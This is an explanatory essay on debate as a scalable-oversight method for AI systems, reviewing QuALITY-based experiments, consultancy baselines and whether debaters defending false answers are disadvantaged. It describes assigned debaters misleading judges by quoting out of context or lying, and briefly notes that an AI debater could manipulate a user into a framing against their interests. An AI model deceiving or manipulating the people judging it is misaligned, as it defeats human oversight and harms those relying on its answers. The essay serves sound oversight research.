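# How debaters defend true and false answers, and why the true side has an advantage

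## Debate before a judge who has not read the text

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two debaters defend rival answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers study it as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check for themselves. Many of the experiments use questions about a short story that the debaters have read and the judge has not, or has only skimmed for a few minutes. One debater defends the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In 2022, researchers at New York University noticed that writers defending correct answers argued differently from those defending incorrect ones, who were at a strong disadvantage when the text clearly settled the question. The case for debate depends on whether this disadvantage is real and holds generally.

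### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

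The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition describes it as making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

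Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate to this field in *AI safety via debate*. They start by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to demonstrate or judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. Others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, they can only recognise when done well. In harder cases still, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a second system to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong, so someone has to find flaws in those too, and so on. This series leads to a debate between two systems.

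In a debate, two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements, and at the end a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

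The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because a debate follows only one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments. The two opponents choose that line, each steering towards the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking a single agent's answer. Judging a debate between two perfect players lets it handle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues say this is only an analogy. With human judges and real systems, the proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

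### Why the experiments use stories

Debate was hard to test in 2018 because no available system was better than people at most tasks worth arguing about. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. The debaters get information that the judge cannot see, and they can pass on only a limited amount of it. In the prototype, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues mentioned that a Wikipedia page with a limit of one word would also work. Whatever a debater reveals has to be genuine, because a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never shown.

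In experiments with texts, the debaters copy short passages, or snippets, from the source and show them to the judge. In several of these experiments, software compares each quotation with the source and marks those that match word for word as verified quotes. Everything else a debater writes is assertion, which the software does not check.

A second line of work led to the same kind of task. In a "sandwiching" experiment, which Cotra proposed in 2021, a model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by choosing tasks that already have an answer key. Reading comprehension also makes expertise easy to acquire. Under the plan Bowman (2022) describes in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, anyone who spends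 about 20 minutes reading a text of some 5,000 words is an expert on it, and everyone else is a layperson.

The text determines the answer, so the experimenters know which debater is right. Using fiction also helps because a judge cannot know from general knowledge what happened aboard an invented spaceship.

Experiments have differed in how much access they give judges to the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges see the whole text for only 90 seconds, alongside one argument for each answer. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. Michael and colleagues withheld the text, except for what debaters quoted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn,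 including at most 250 characters of quotation, so a full round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story and ran three rounds with up to 150 words per argument.

Some researchers question whether hiding a text from the judge is a good model of the real problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this limitation artificial and expect the gap between people and superhuman systems to extend to mathematics, logic and creativity as well as information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, show the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so debate has to help the judge check the answer rather than find passages. Carro, Mester and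 colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also hide nothing. They have a strong model debate little-known science and technology before judges who are laypeople or less capable models.

The reasons for hiding the text from the judge are mostly practical. A judge who has the whole story can ignore the debaters and work out the answer alone, so withholding it makes the judge rely on what they provide. Khan and colleagues add that the most capable model available can then serve as the judge, since it lacks only the text. That seems a fair reason to begin with stories, but it limits what the experiments can show, because a debater cannot settle a disputed step in a proof by quoting a sentence.

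### QuALITY and its hard questions

Most of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The texts are 285 stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and 96 magazine articles and other works of non-fiction. The researchers hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. Each writer read a text in full and wrote ten questions with four options each.

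Two groups of readers then tested every question. In the speed test, five people saw the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and five more seconds to answer. In the untimed test, three or five other people read the whole text before answering. They also reported whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting, called the "best distractor".

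Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of the untimed readers agreed on an answer and a majority called the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the speed readers got wrong, and the question writers earned a bonus for each of these. "Hard" therefore means hard for someone in a hurry, not that careful readers disagree, although they sometimes do. When new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of the hard ones.

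Debate researchers filter the questions further for this reason. Michael and colleagues used only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and dropped those a reader could answer from a sentence or two of context. Khan and colleagues also required every untimed reader to have called the question answerable and unambiguous.

They also cut the four options to two, and the choice of wrong option affects how much support the false answer has. Both of these teams used the best distractor. In their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues used a wrong option that at least three of five hurried readers had picked, or that more than half of the careful readers had named as the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues generally picked a wrong option at random. One question from the Parrish experiments asks what an alien ship's main concern is. Much of the story fits both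 the correct option, delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect one, delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

### Why one debater has to defend a falsehood

In the original debate proposal, no one has to defend a false answer. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage because no one trains a system specifically to deceive. In their own experiments, however, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, because people tend to tell the truth and there is no contest to observe if both debaters pick the correct answer. With fixed roles, they can also infer that honesty is the best strategy if the honest player beats any liar. An agent trained to play as well as possible would then become honest.

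Assigning a normally helpful model to argue for a wrong answer also puts it under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for that answer. Bowman and colleagues see this as an advantage, because judges then face capable misleading behaviour and researchers don't have to find a model that misleads unprompted.

The debaters also need a reason to try. In both of their experiments, Parrish and colleagues paid writers a bonus when a judge chose the answer they were defending, and in the two-turn version the bonus was higher for a win with the incorrect answer. The judge must also not be able to identify the false side from incidental cues. Michael and colleagues held each speech until both were ready, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer. Khan and colleagues advise giving both models the same instructions. A model that learns it has the wrong answer is more likely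 to concede, which makes the debate useless as a test.

The true side is the debater with the correct answer, and the false side is the debater with the incorrect one. Papers usually call them the "honest debater" and the "dishonest debater", which is misleading because the words describe the debaters' assignments, not their conduct. A true-side debater can exaggerate or misquote, and Khan and colleagues list an honest debater's use of unverified quotes among the causes of wrong verdicts. A false-side debater can write only accurate sentences and leave the judge to draw the wrong conclusion, or can sincerely believe the wrong answer and so be mistaken rather than lying.

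Some researchers object to forcing debaters to defend an assigned answer. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer that the model itself would have given and the other has to oppose it. They consider this closer to how debate would work in training. Elasky and colleagues go further and let a critic either agree or disagree with a proposed solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player writes a solution and another criticises it, and neither is assigned a correct or incorrect answer in advance. These designs are more realistic, but they give a less direct comparison of the two sides, because the questions on which a capable model picks the wrong answer are probably harder than average, a difference that random assignment removes.

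### Consultancy, the comparison with one adviser

To find out what the opponent contributes, Michael and colleagues removed the opponent in a procedure they named consultancy. A single adviser, the consultant, defends one of the two answers while the judge asks questions. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and gets twice the space of a debater so that the judge can see as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. Khan and colleagues run every question twice, once with the consultant defending each answer, as do Kenton and colleagues.

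Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which one person hears from one expert of unknown reliability and nobody contradicts the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure where a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant defends the correct answer only half the time and a real assistant may well be right more often. They also examine "open consultancy", in which the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen itself.

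### Judge accuracy and the true side's win rate

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. In a debate, exactly one debater defends that answer, so the judge is right whenever the true side wins and wrong whenever it loses:

judge accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ all debates = true-side wins ÷ all debates = the true side's win rate

If the true side wins 70 debates out of 100, judge accuracy is 70% and the false side's win rate is 30%. When judges can abstain, as they could in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, the remaining 30% includes any abstentions as well as the false side's wins.

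A side's win rate is different from a debater's win rate. Khan and colleagues measure a model's persuasiveness by having it argue both answers to each question and averaging its wins. A model that debates a copy of itself therefore scores 50%, however accurate the judge is.

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy can differ from the consultants' win rate. The judge is right to accept a consultant who defends the correct answer and to reject one who defends the wrong answer, so accuracy is the average of those two rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the consultants who defend correct answers and 40% of those who defend wrong ones. Accuracy is then (90 + 60) ÷ 2 = 75%, but the consultants' win rate is (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65%.

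A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a true-side win rate above 50% is the first sign of an advantage. Some of that excess may come from the judge rather than the debate. The wording of a question can reveal the answer, and a judge with 90 seconds to look at the text may find the right paragraph by chance. Khan and colleagues therefore also test a "naive" judge, who sees only the question and the two answers.

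## The experiments in which the pattern was seen

The observation about true and false sides came from two experiments with another purpose. In the single-turn study, published in April 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether an argument for each of two answers would help people who had no time to read the story. They also hoped to collect examples for training a language model to argue for an answer and cite its evidence.

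### One argument for each answer

The researchers recruited writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Of 112 applicants, 24 completed a paid trial and the best 14 stayed on. Each writer read a whole text and then defended one assigned answer to each question about it. Roughly half of the assigned answers were correct. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, or about 80 words, and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

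One story is about Si Pond, a space pilot, and the question is what clearly showed his humility. The correct option is that he did not expect people at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, to treat him as a celebrity. The incorrect option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The true-side writer quoted Si's wonder at being in the bar, his confusion when a woman notices his space pin, and his awe of her. The false-side writer quoted passages in which Si is content with a small income and would have liked a more tangible reward than a watch. These quotations are genuine and do suggest an unpretentious man, but a judge in a hurry could easily miss that none of them describes his behaviour at the banquet.

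The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before opening the full story, which started a 90-second timer. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had both writers' snippets, and could click on a snippet to see it in the text. In the full version they had the arguments as well. Three judges answered each question, and nobody saw the same question in two conditions. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer.

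Snippets helped the judges and arguments did not. An appendix gives the percentages of correct answers, divided by how the researchers had picked the wrong option:

| Why the researchers picked the wrong option | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers chose it and careful readers found it the most tempting | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
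| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The top row covers about half of the questions. In all three rows, judges did best with snippets and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect, which seems right given that the gap in the top row is 1.6 points. The gain from snippets is more interesting, because writers defending the false answer had picked about half of them, and judges still chose the true answer more often with the snippets than with the story alone.

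The judges may not have read the arguments closely. The median judge took 54 seconds with the story and snippets, and 57 seconds when there were arguments too. Two full-length arguments come to roughly 170 words, too many for most people to read in three seconds, so judges either skimmed them or read them instead of the story. They weren't simply careless, since the median judge got 88.9% of the attention checks right. These checks made up about a tenth of the tasks. In some, for example, an argument from a different question was attached to the wrong option.

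In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 judges reported using the arguments. Another 21 mistrusted them and either ignored them from the start or gave up on them after finding them too misleading. The remaining 19 gave answers the researchers could not classify. Judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

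An option's share of the votes rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in its argument and by 4.2 points for every extra snippet, whether or not the option was correct. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length. Parrish and colleagues also looked for words that might distinguish correct arguments from incorrect ones, or effective arguments from ineffective ones, and found no clear pattern.

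### Paying more for a false win

The researchers assumed from the start that a convincing case is harder to write for an incorrect answer than for a correct one, so they paid a writer $0.50 for each judge who chose an incorrect answer the writer had defended, and $0.10 for each judge who chose a correct one. At these rates, the two sides would earn the same if the false side persuaded one judge in six.

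The researchers did not tell writers which rate applied to an argument while they were writing it. They revealed which answers were correct only when they reported how the judges had voted. Someone who had just read the whole story could usually, but not always, have worked out which answer was correct.

In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid $0.20 for a true-side win and $0.75 for a false-side win, again because arguing against a correct answer is harder. They also paid the $0.75 when a judge abstained, so a false-side writer could earn the full bonus without convincing anyone of the false answer.

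These payments affect how to read the researchers' later remark about a strong disadvantage. With equal bonuses, false-side writers might have expected to lose and put in less effort, and their arguments would then have been weak because of low effort rather than because the answers were false. The larger bonus makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Adding a counter-argument

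In the single-turn study, neither writer saw the other's argument. Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why some judges found the arguments more misleading than helpful. The two-turn study, which followed in October 2022, tested the idea that debate may work only when each side can point to specific flaws in the other's case.

The researchers kept the original arguments and hired new writers to answer them (10 according to the main text, 12 according to an appendix). They told these writers to respond to the original argument instead of making a new case for the other answer. Writers could add snippets if they thought it would help. In a sample the researchers later read closely, 90% of the true side's counter-arguments and 85% of the false side's clearly responded to the opposing argument.

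The researchers also chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 freelancers, giving preference to teachers, writers and lawyers, and ran a pilot in which these judges answered questions with no time limit until they opened the story. The 16 most accurate judges went on to the main experiment. The researchers allowed five minutes per judgment, based on how long these judges had taken in the pilot.

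Each judge answered a question twice, once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw the snippets without any arguments. There was no condition with the story alone, because the single-turn study had already shown that snippets help.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with certainty in one answer at each end and abstention in the middle. Under the initial payment rule, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected. Some said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive, or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75% and told the judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong.

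| Abstaining pays below | Judgment | What the judge had besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 60% | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| 60% | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
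| 75% | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| 75% | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the 60% rule, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them, and adding counter-arguments did not eliminate the difference. Judges who read arguments were also confidently wrong more often. Under the 75% rule, the share of incorrect answers was about the same with or without arguments. With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments, the counter-arguments nor the payment rule had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few percentage points, but it gives no evidence that adding one round of rebuttal makes arguments more helpful to judges.

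### How the writers argued

The null result may have occurred because the writers did a poor job. To check, four of the researchers read four randomly chosen texts in full, with two readers per text, and rated every argument and counter-argument from 1 to 10. For five questions per text, 20 in all, they also noted which strategies the writers had used and whether the text would have supported a much more convincing argument.

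Parrish and colleagues found at least two kinds of question, one of which was clear-cut, with one answer clearly correct and the other false. On these questions, writers defending the correct answer tended to point to whatever facts they could find and build their arguments around key snippets. Writers defending the incorrect answer used a wider range of tactics, "sometimes being misleading by taking facts out of context or by lying". Parrish and colleagues concluded that the writer with the incorrect answer was at a strong disadvantage on these questions.

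The other kind of question was interpretive, such as what mood a story has. The two arguments seemed more evenly matched on these questions, and several raters thought the questions might be truly debatable. Both answers could be correct, with one merely better or more complete. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments, had a similar difficulty with questions about implied meaning.

The average quality ratings were close together:

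| | For the correct answer | For the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The raters scored each argument by asking themselves whether they could think of a more convincing or more suitable one for the same answer. A 7.2 for a false-side argument therefore means that the writer did fairly well for someone assigned a false answer, not that the argument was nearly as convincing as the true side's. Parrish and colleagues chose this measure so as not to penalise writers for having the harder answer. The scores show that both sides made a reasonable effort, but they don't measure how large the false side's disadvantage was.

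Even the small gaps in the ratings may come from the method. Parrish and colleagues note that there are more ways to mislead a reader about a story than to be accurate. A rater reading an argument for the false side is thus more likely to have had a different argument in mind, and to mark the writer down for not using it. The two raters' scores for the same item also differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average, more than the gaps of 0.3 and 0.8 points between the two sides.

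The claim of a strong disadvantage therefore rests on a few careful readers' impressions of a small sample. The researchers did not count how often false-side writers lied or took a passage out of context, so "sometimes" could mean two of the 20 questions or twelve. They also did not describe the other strategies, some of which may have been honest. Most importantly, they did not report win rates separately for clear-cut and interpretive questions, which would have directly tested their observation.

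It is also hard to know which false statements were lies, because the raters had only the text and could not see what the writers believed. The people who wrote the opening arguments had not been told which answers were correct, so some of them may have misread the story and believed the false things they wrote.

### Why judges gained nothing from the false side's weakness

Judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who did not, even though false answers are much harder to defend. This is partly because the two findings use different baselines. The true side won most of the debates. At the first judgment under the 60% rule, judges who read the arguments chose the correct answer 3.6 times as often as the incorrect one. But the ratio was 4.4 for judges who had only the story and the snippets, so most judges favored the correct answer even without arguments. The arguments may have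 helped the false side slightly, though the difference is within the noise.

The raters had also read the story, so they were much better placed than the judges to recognise an argument that misused it. Bowman, who worked on both studies, said of the single-turn result that one of the two arguments was quite misleading in most cases, but that readers under the time limit could not reliably tell which one. In such cases the false side has the worse argument, but the judge cannot see that.

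Parrish and colleagues suspected that interpretive questions were a particular problem. They had already removed questions that the QuALITY data marked as ambiguous, but some with two defensible answers evidently remained. These could hide a benefit on clear-cut questions. If arguments raised accuracy by six points on clear-cut questions and lowered it by six points on an equal number of interpretive ones, the average would not change. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it without separate results for each kind of question.

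A shortage of time seems less likely to fully explain why the arguments didn't help. In pilots for the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference, with judges slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. They acknowledged that two minutes might still be too short, but the arguments didn't help in the two-turn study either, even with five minutes.

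Researchers drew different lessons from the null results. After the single-turn study, Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, although they might have to become quite complicated. He thought that if they could not, this would be an important finding about debate or human reasoning. Bowman accepted that debate fails to reach the correct answer in at least some non-trivial cases. He wanted to find out which families of questions it works for and whether it fails gracefully, so that every debate ends in either a correct verdict or a draw. The two-turn study also fell short of that standard, since judges who had read both the arguments and the counter-arguments chose the incorrect answer 13.3% of the time even when abstaining was well rewarded. Bowman's group remained broadly optimistic about debate,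 but not on this task with so little time and discussion.

The same group then ran longer debates with better results, and Michael and colleagues used the comparison to explain the earlier failures. They point out that judges in 2022 could skim the story, and may have paid the arguments little attention because they learned much more from the story than from the debaters. The survey supports this, since nearly a quarter of judges reported ignoring the arguments. Judges also could not ask questions, so they could not make a writer explain a suspicious quotation.

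Michael and colleagues' other explanation is that the 2022 debates ended after a single refutation, and a debater who expects no further challenge has less reason to avoid lying. The writers had even less reason to avoid it in their opening arguments, which they wrote for the single-turn study, where nobody would reply. The two-turn study reused those arguments unchanged, so although its counter-arguments could expose a misleading claim, the prospect of exposure could not have discouraged the writer from making it.

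## What makes an answer clearly true or false

Parrish and colleagues noticed the false side's strong disadvantage only on clear-cut questions, so testing it requires telling those questions apart from interpretive ones. They gave no rule for doing this.

In practice, a question is clear-cut if passages in the text, read in context, rule out one answer, and interpretive if a careful reader could still defend both. Reading in context means reading enough of the surrounding story to know who is speaking, when, and whether they mean it.

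Suppose a courier called Ilse misses a flight to the Moon in a story, and the question is why. One answer is that a storm closed the spaceport, and the other is that she overslept. Late in the story, Ilse stands at the gate an hour before departure and reads that the storm has grounded every flight. Nobody who has read that scene can believe she missed the flight by oversleeping. The debater defending that answer might find an earlier chapter in which she sleeps through her alarm, but would have to hide that this happened on another day. The opponent only has to show the judge the scene at the gate.

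The question about the alien ship's main concern also comes close to passing the test. Its two answers differ only in whether the ship is taking its passengers to its masters or to bounty hunters. In one of the true side's snippets, the ship's machine tells the passengers that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". Unless the machine is lying, that rules out bounty hunters. The true side also argued that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quote can show this, so a judge who cannot search the text has to take it on trust.

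Vague wording can leave a question unclear when the facts would otherwise settle it. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had models debate questions such as whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research or constrained an existing market. They told each debater to argue consistently with a broader position, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit the ambiguity and say the same thing in different words.

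### Si Pond's humility

The question about what clearly showed Si Pond's humility is harder to classify, because the story, Mack Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963), contains evidence against both answers. The answer marked correct is that he did not expect celebrity treatment at the Kudos Room, and the incorrect one is his quaint behaviour at the banquet.

The quaint thing at the banquet is the watch, which winds itself from the wearer's movements. Si makes "a halting little talk", which could pass for modesty, but he is "grinning inwardly" because the officials can no longer make him fly. Before going to the Kudos Room, he carefully pins on his space badge because he thinks a bit of prestige won't hurt on a night out. When a woman at the bar notices it, he tells her that only people who have flown at least to the Moon can wear one. Some evidence does support the marked answer, since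 he looks around the room for celebrities, is disappointed to recognise none, and apparently doesn't think that he might be one himself.

This evidence doesn't quite rule out either answer, so the question is interpretive, though the marked answer seems somewhat better. The arguments that Parrish and colleagues collected for this question are also more alike than their labels, "correct" and "incorrect", suggest, because both writers stretched their evidence. The true-side writer quoted Si's discomfort at the bar as a sign that he plays down his status. But in the story, he is uncomfortable because the woman suddenly changes from cold to interested, and he then explains what the badge means. The false-side writer quoted Si's wish for a more tangible reward than a watch, but left out the next words, which name the reward as some shares for his portfolio. A judge who noticed either problem would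 still not know which answer to choose.

### Why the two sides argue alike on interpretive questions

When a question is clear-cut, the false side has to get around the passage that settles it, and the opponent can expose the attempt. But both sides of an interpretive question can quote accurately and draw a reasonable conclusion. Some writers still distort the text, as with Si, but they don't need to. If the argument is honest, the opponent has no lie to expose and can only offer another reading. Emphasis may then decide the debate, because the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

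The true side may also be unable to explain why its reading is right. In a comment on Bowman's post about the single-turn study, Barnes described the results of trying debate on a short story. Barnes wrote that human debaters "don't really know why they believe" that a text does or doesn't imply something. They start with expectations about what the text might mean, which a debate cannot really justify. Style and word choice then shift their view, but they often cannot tell which words did it. Barnes concluded that debate would not work robustly in such cases, but guessed that the single-turn study was limited mainly by its lack of depth.

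Barnes also described cases where the evidence is spread across many weak quotations. Suppose ten quotations each favour one answer by odds of 1.2 to 1, and the judge starts at even odds. If the quotations are independent, their odds multiply to about 6 to 1, and the judge should be 86% confident. If all ten reflect the same quirk of the author's style, they count for little more than one, and the judge should be only about 55% confident. An honest debater has to estimate which case is closer to the truth and persuade the judge of it, usually with room for only a few quotations.

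Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about expert intuition and knowledge of language, which people may not be able to justify briefly. In their debates between people, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so most of the questions probably depended on a few passages, as one would expect if most were clear-cut.

### How often the marked answer is right

Michael and colleagues also asked their debaters, who had read the stories, to rate whether the answer marked correct in QuALITY really was correct, from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). A 3 meant that the question was disputable and favoured both answers equally. The debaters gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%.

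These ratings give a rough ceiling on judge accuracy. Even a judge who understood the story perfectly would match the answer key only half the time on the questions rated 3. If that judge never matched it on the questions rated 1 or 2, and always did on the rest, the ceiling would be:

87% + (10% ÷ 2) = 92%

Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, a difference that may come from rounding. Judges in their human debates reached 84%, so the gap left to explain is about half what it would be if the ceiling were 100%.

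Some interpretive questions evidently get through even careful filtering. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, of which there were only about two dozen. They blamed a bad question in roughly three of them (13%), a dispute over slight differences in meaning in two (8%), and an answer that required large guesses beyond the text in one (4%).

The true ceiling may be higher than 92.5%, because debaters and judges can sometimes guess the marked answer even when it is wrong. One question asks for the specialties of a Red Doctor and a Green Doctor. The options were "blood, brain" and "unknown", but both are wrong because the story gives the specialties as medicine and surgery. The debater defending "blood, brain" admitted this immediately, quoted the passage, and tried to work out what the question writer had been thinking. The debater defending "unknown",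 the marked answer, claimed, contrary to the passage, that the doctors had no specialties and split their tasks equally. The judge, "deeply confused", chose "unknown" with 60% confidence, which counted as correct.

The ratings could also be too generous. The debaters saw which answer was marked correct before they filled in the form, and this may have made that answer seem more convincing.

Michael and colleagues rewarded judges for choosing the answer marked correct, so when a question was faulty, debaters argued about what its writer had in mind. People who ask an AI system a real question have no answer key. Michael and colleagues say that debaters would then have to use the person's situation and reasons for asking to resolve any ambiguity. They also warn that a debater could manipulate the person into accepting a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the person's interests.

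### Arguing against one's own belief

Debaters who have read a story usually know which answer is right, so experiments with clear-cut questions rarely separate the effect of defending a false answer from the effect of defending an answer the debater doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied belief separately by using questions without an answer key. They point out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer might defend it as effectively as the opponent defends the right one.

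They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They put each question five times to each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model became inconsistent, leaving 145. Each model debated each of the others, and each debater had three turns. In the version where both debaters wrote at the same time, every model argued both sides of every question. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

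The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own beliefs, though the size of the gap varied. In debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly level with o3 when each defended its own beliefs, but it was much weaker overall because it did poorly when it argued against its own beliefs. Consultants, who had no opponent, also won more often when they defended what they believed.

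The results for argument quality were the opposite. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. The two judges also had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which position was right after a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat compared isolated arguments, and a well-written argument can still support the less plausible position.

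Carro and colleagues' persuasiveness result seems too weak to support their claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Some of their questions have an answer that almost everyone would prefer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. If the debaters and the judge all agree on the answer, a model defending its own belief also has the easier position and a sympathetic judge. The researchers dropped questions on which the models wavered, which probably made such agreement more common. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a question agreed with one another 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Every model argued both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair but does not separate the effect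 of belief from the effect of a position's popularity. A better test would use questions on which the models disagree, and compare how well models that believe an answer and models that don't can defend it.

### Clear only to someone who has read the text

One objection to this distinction is that an answer is "clearly true" only to someone who has read the text, whereas debate is supposed to help a judge who hasn't. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates nearly undecided, with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

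One of their stories is about Pashkov, a Russian spy who sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The question is whether he wants to use them as scapegoats (the answer marked correct) or wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. During the sale he tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", which makes the wrong answer look right. Later he plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and they are arrested, complaining that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. He could have had both motives, but a reader who knows about the invoice will probably take the remark about the United States as sales talk.

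In a debate on this question, the judge's confidence in the marked answer fell from 50% to 30% after the opening speeches, then rose to 60% and then 99% as the true side quoted and explained the later scenes. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer, mentioning the arrests but leaving out the fact that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

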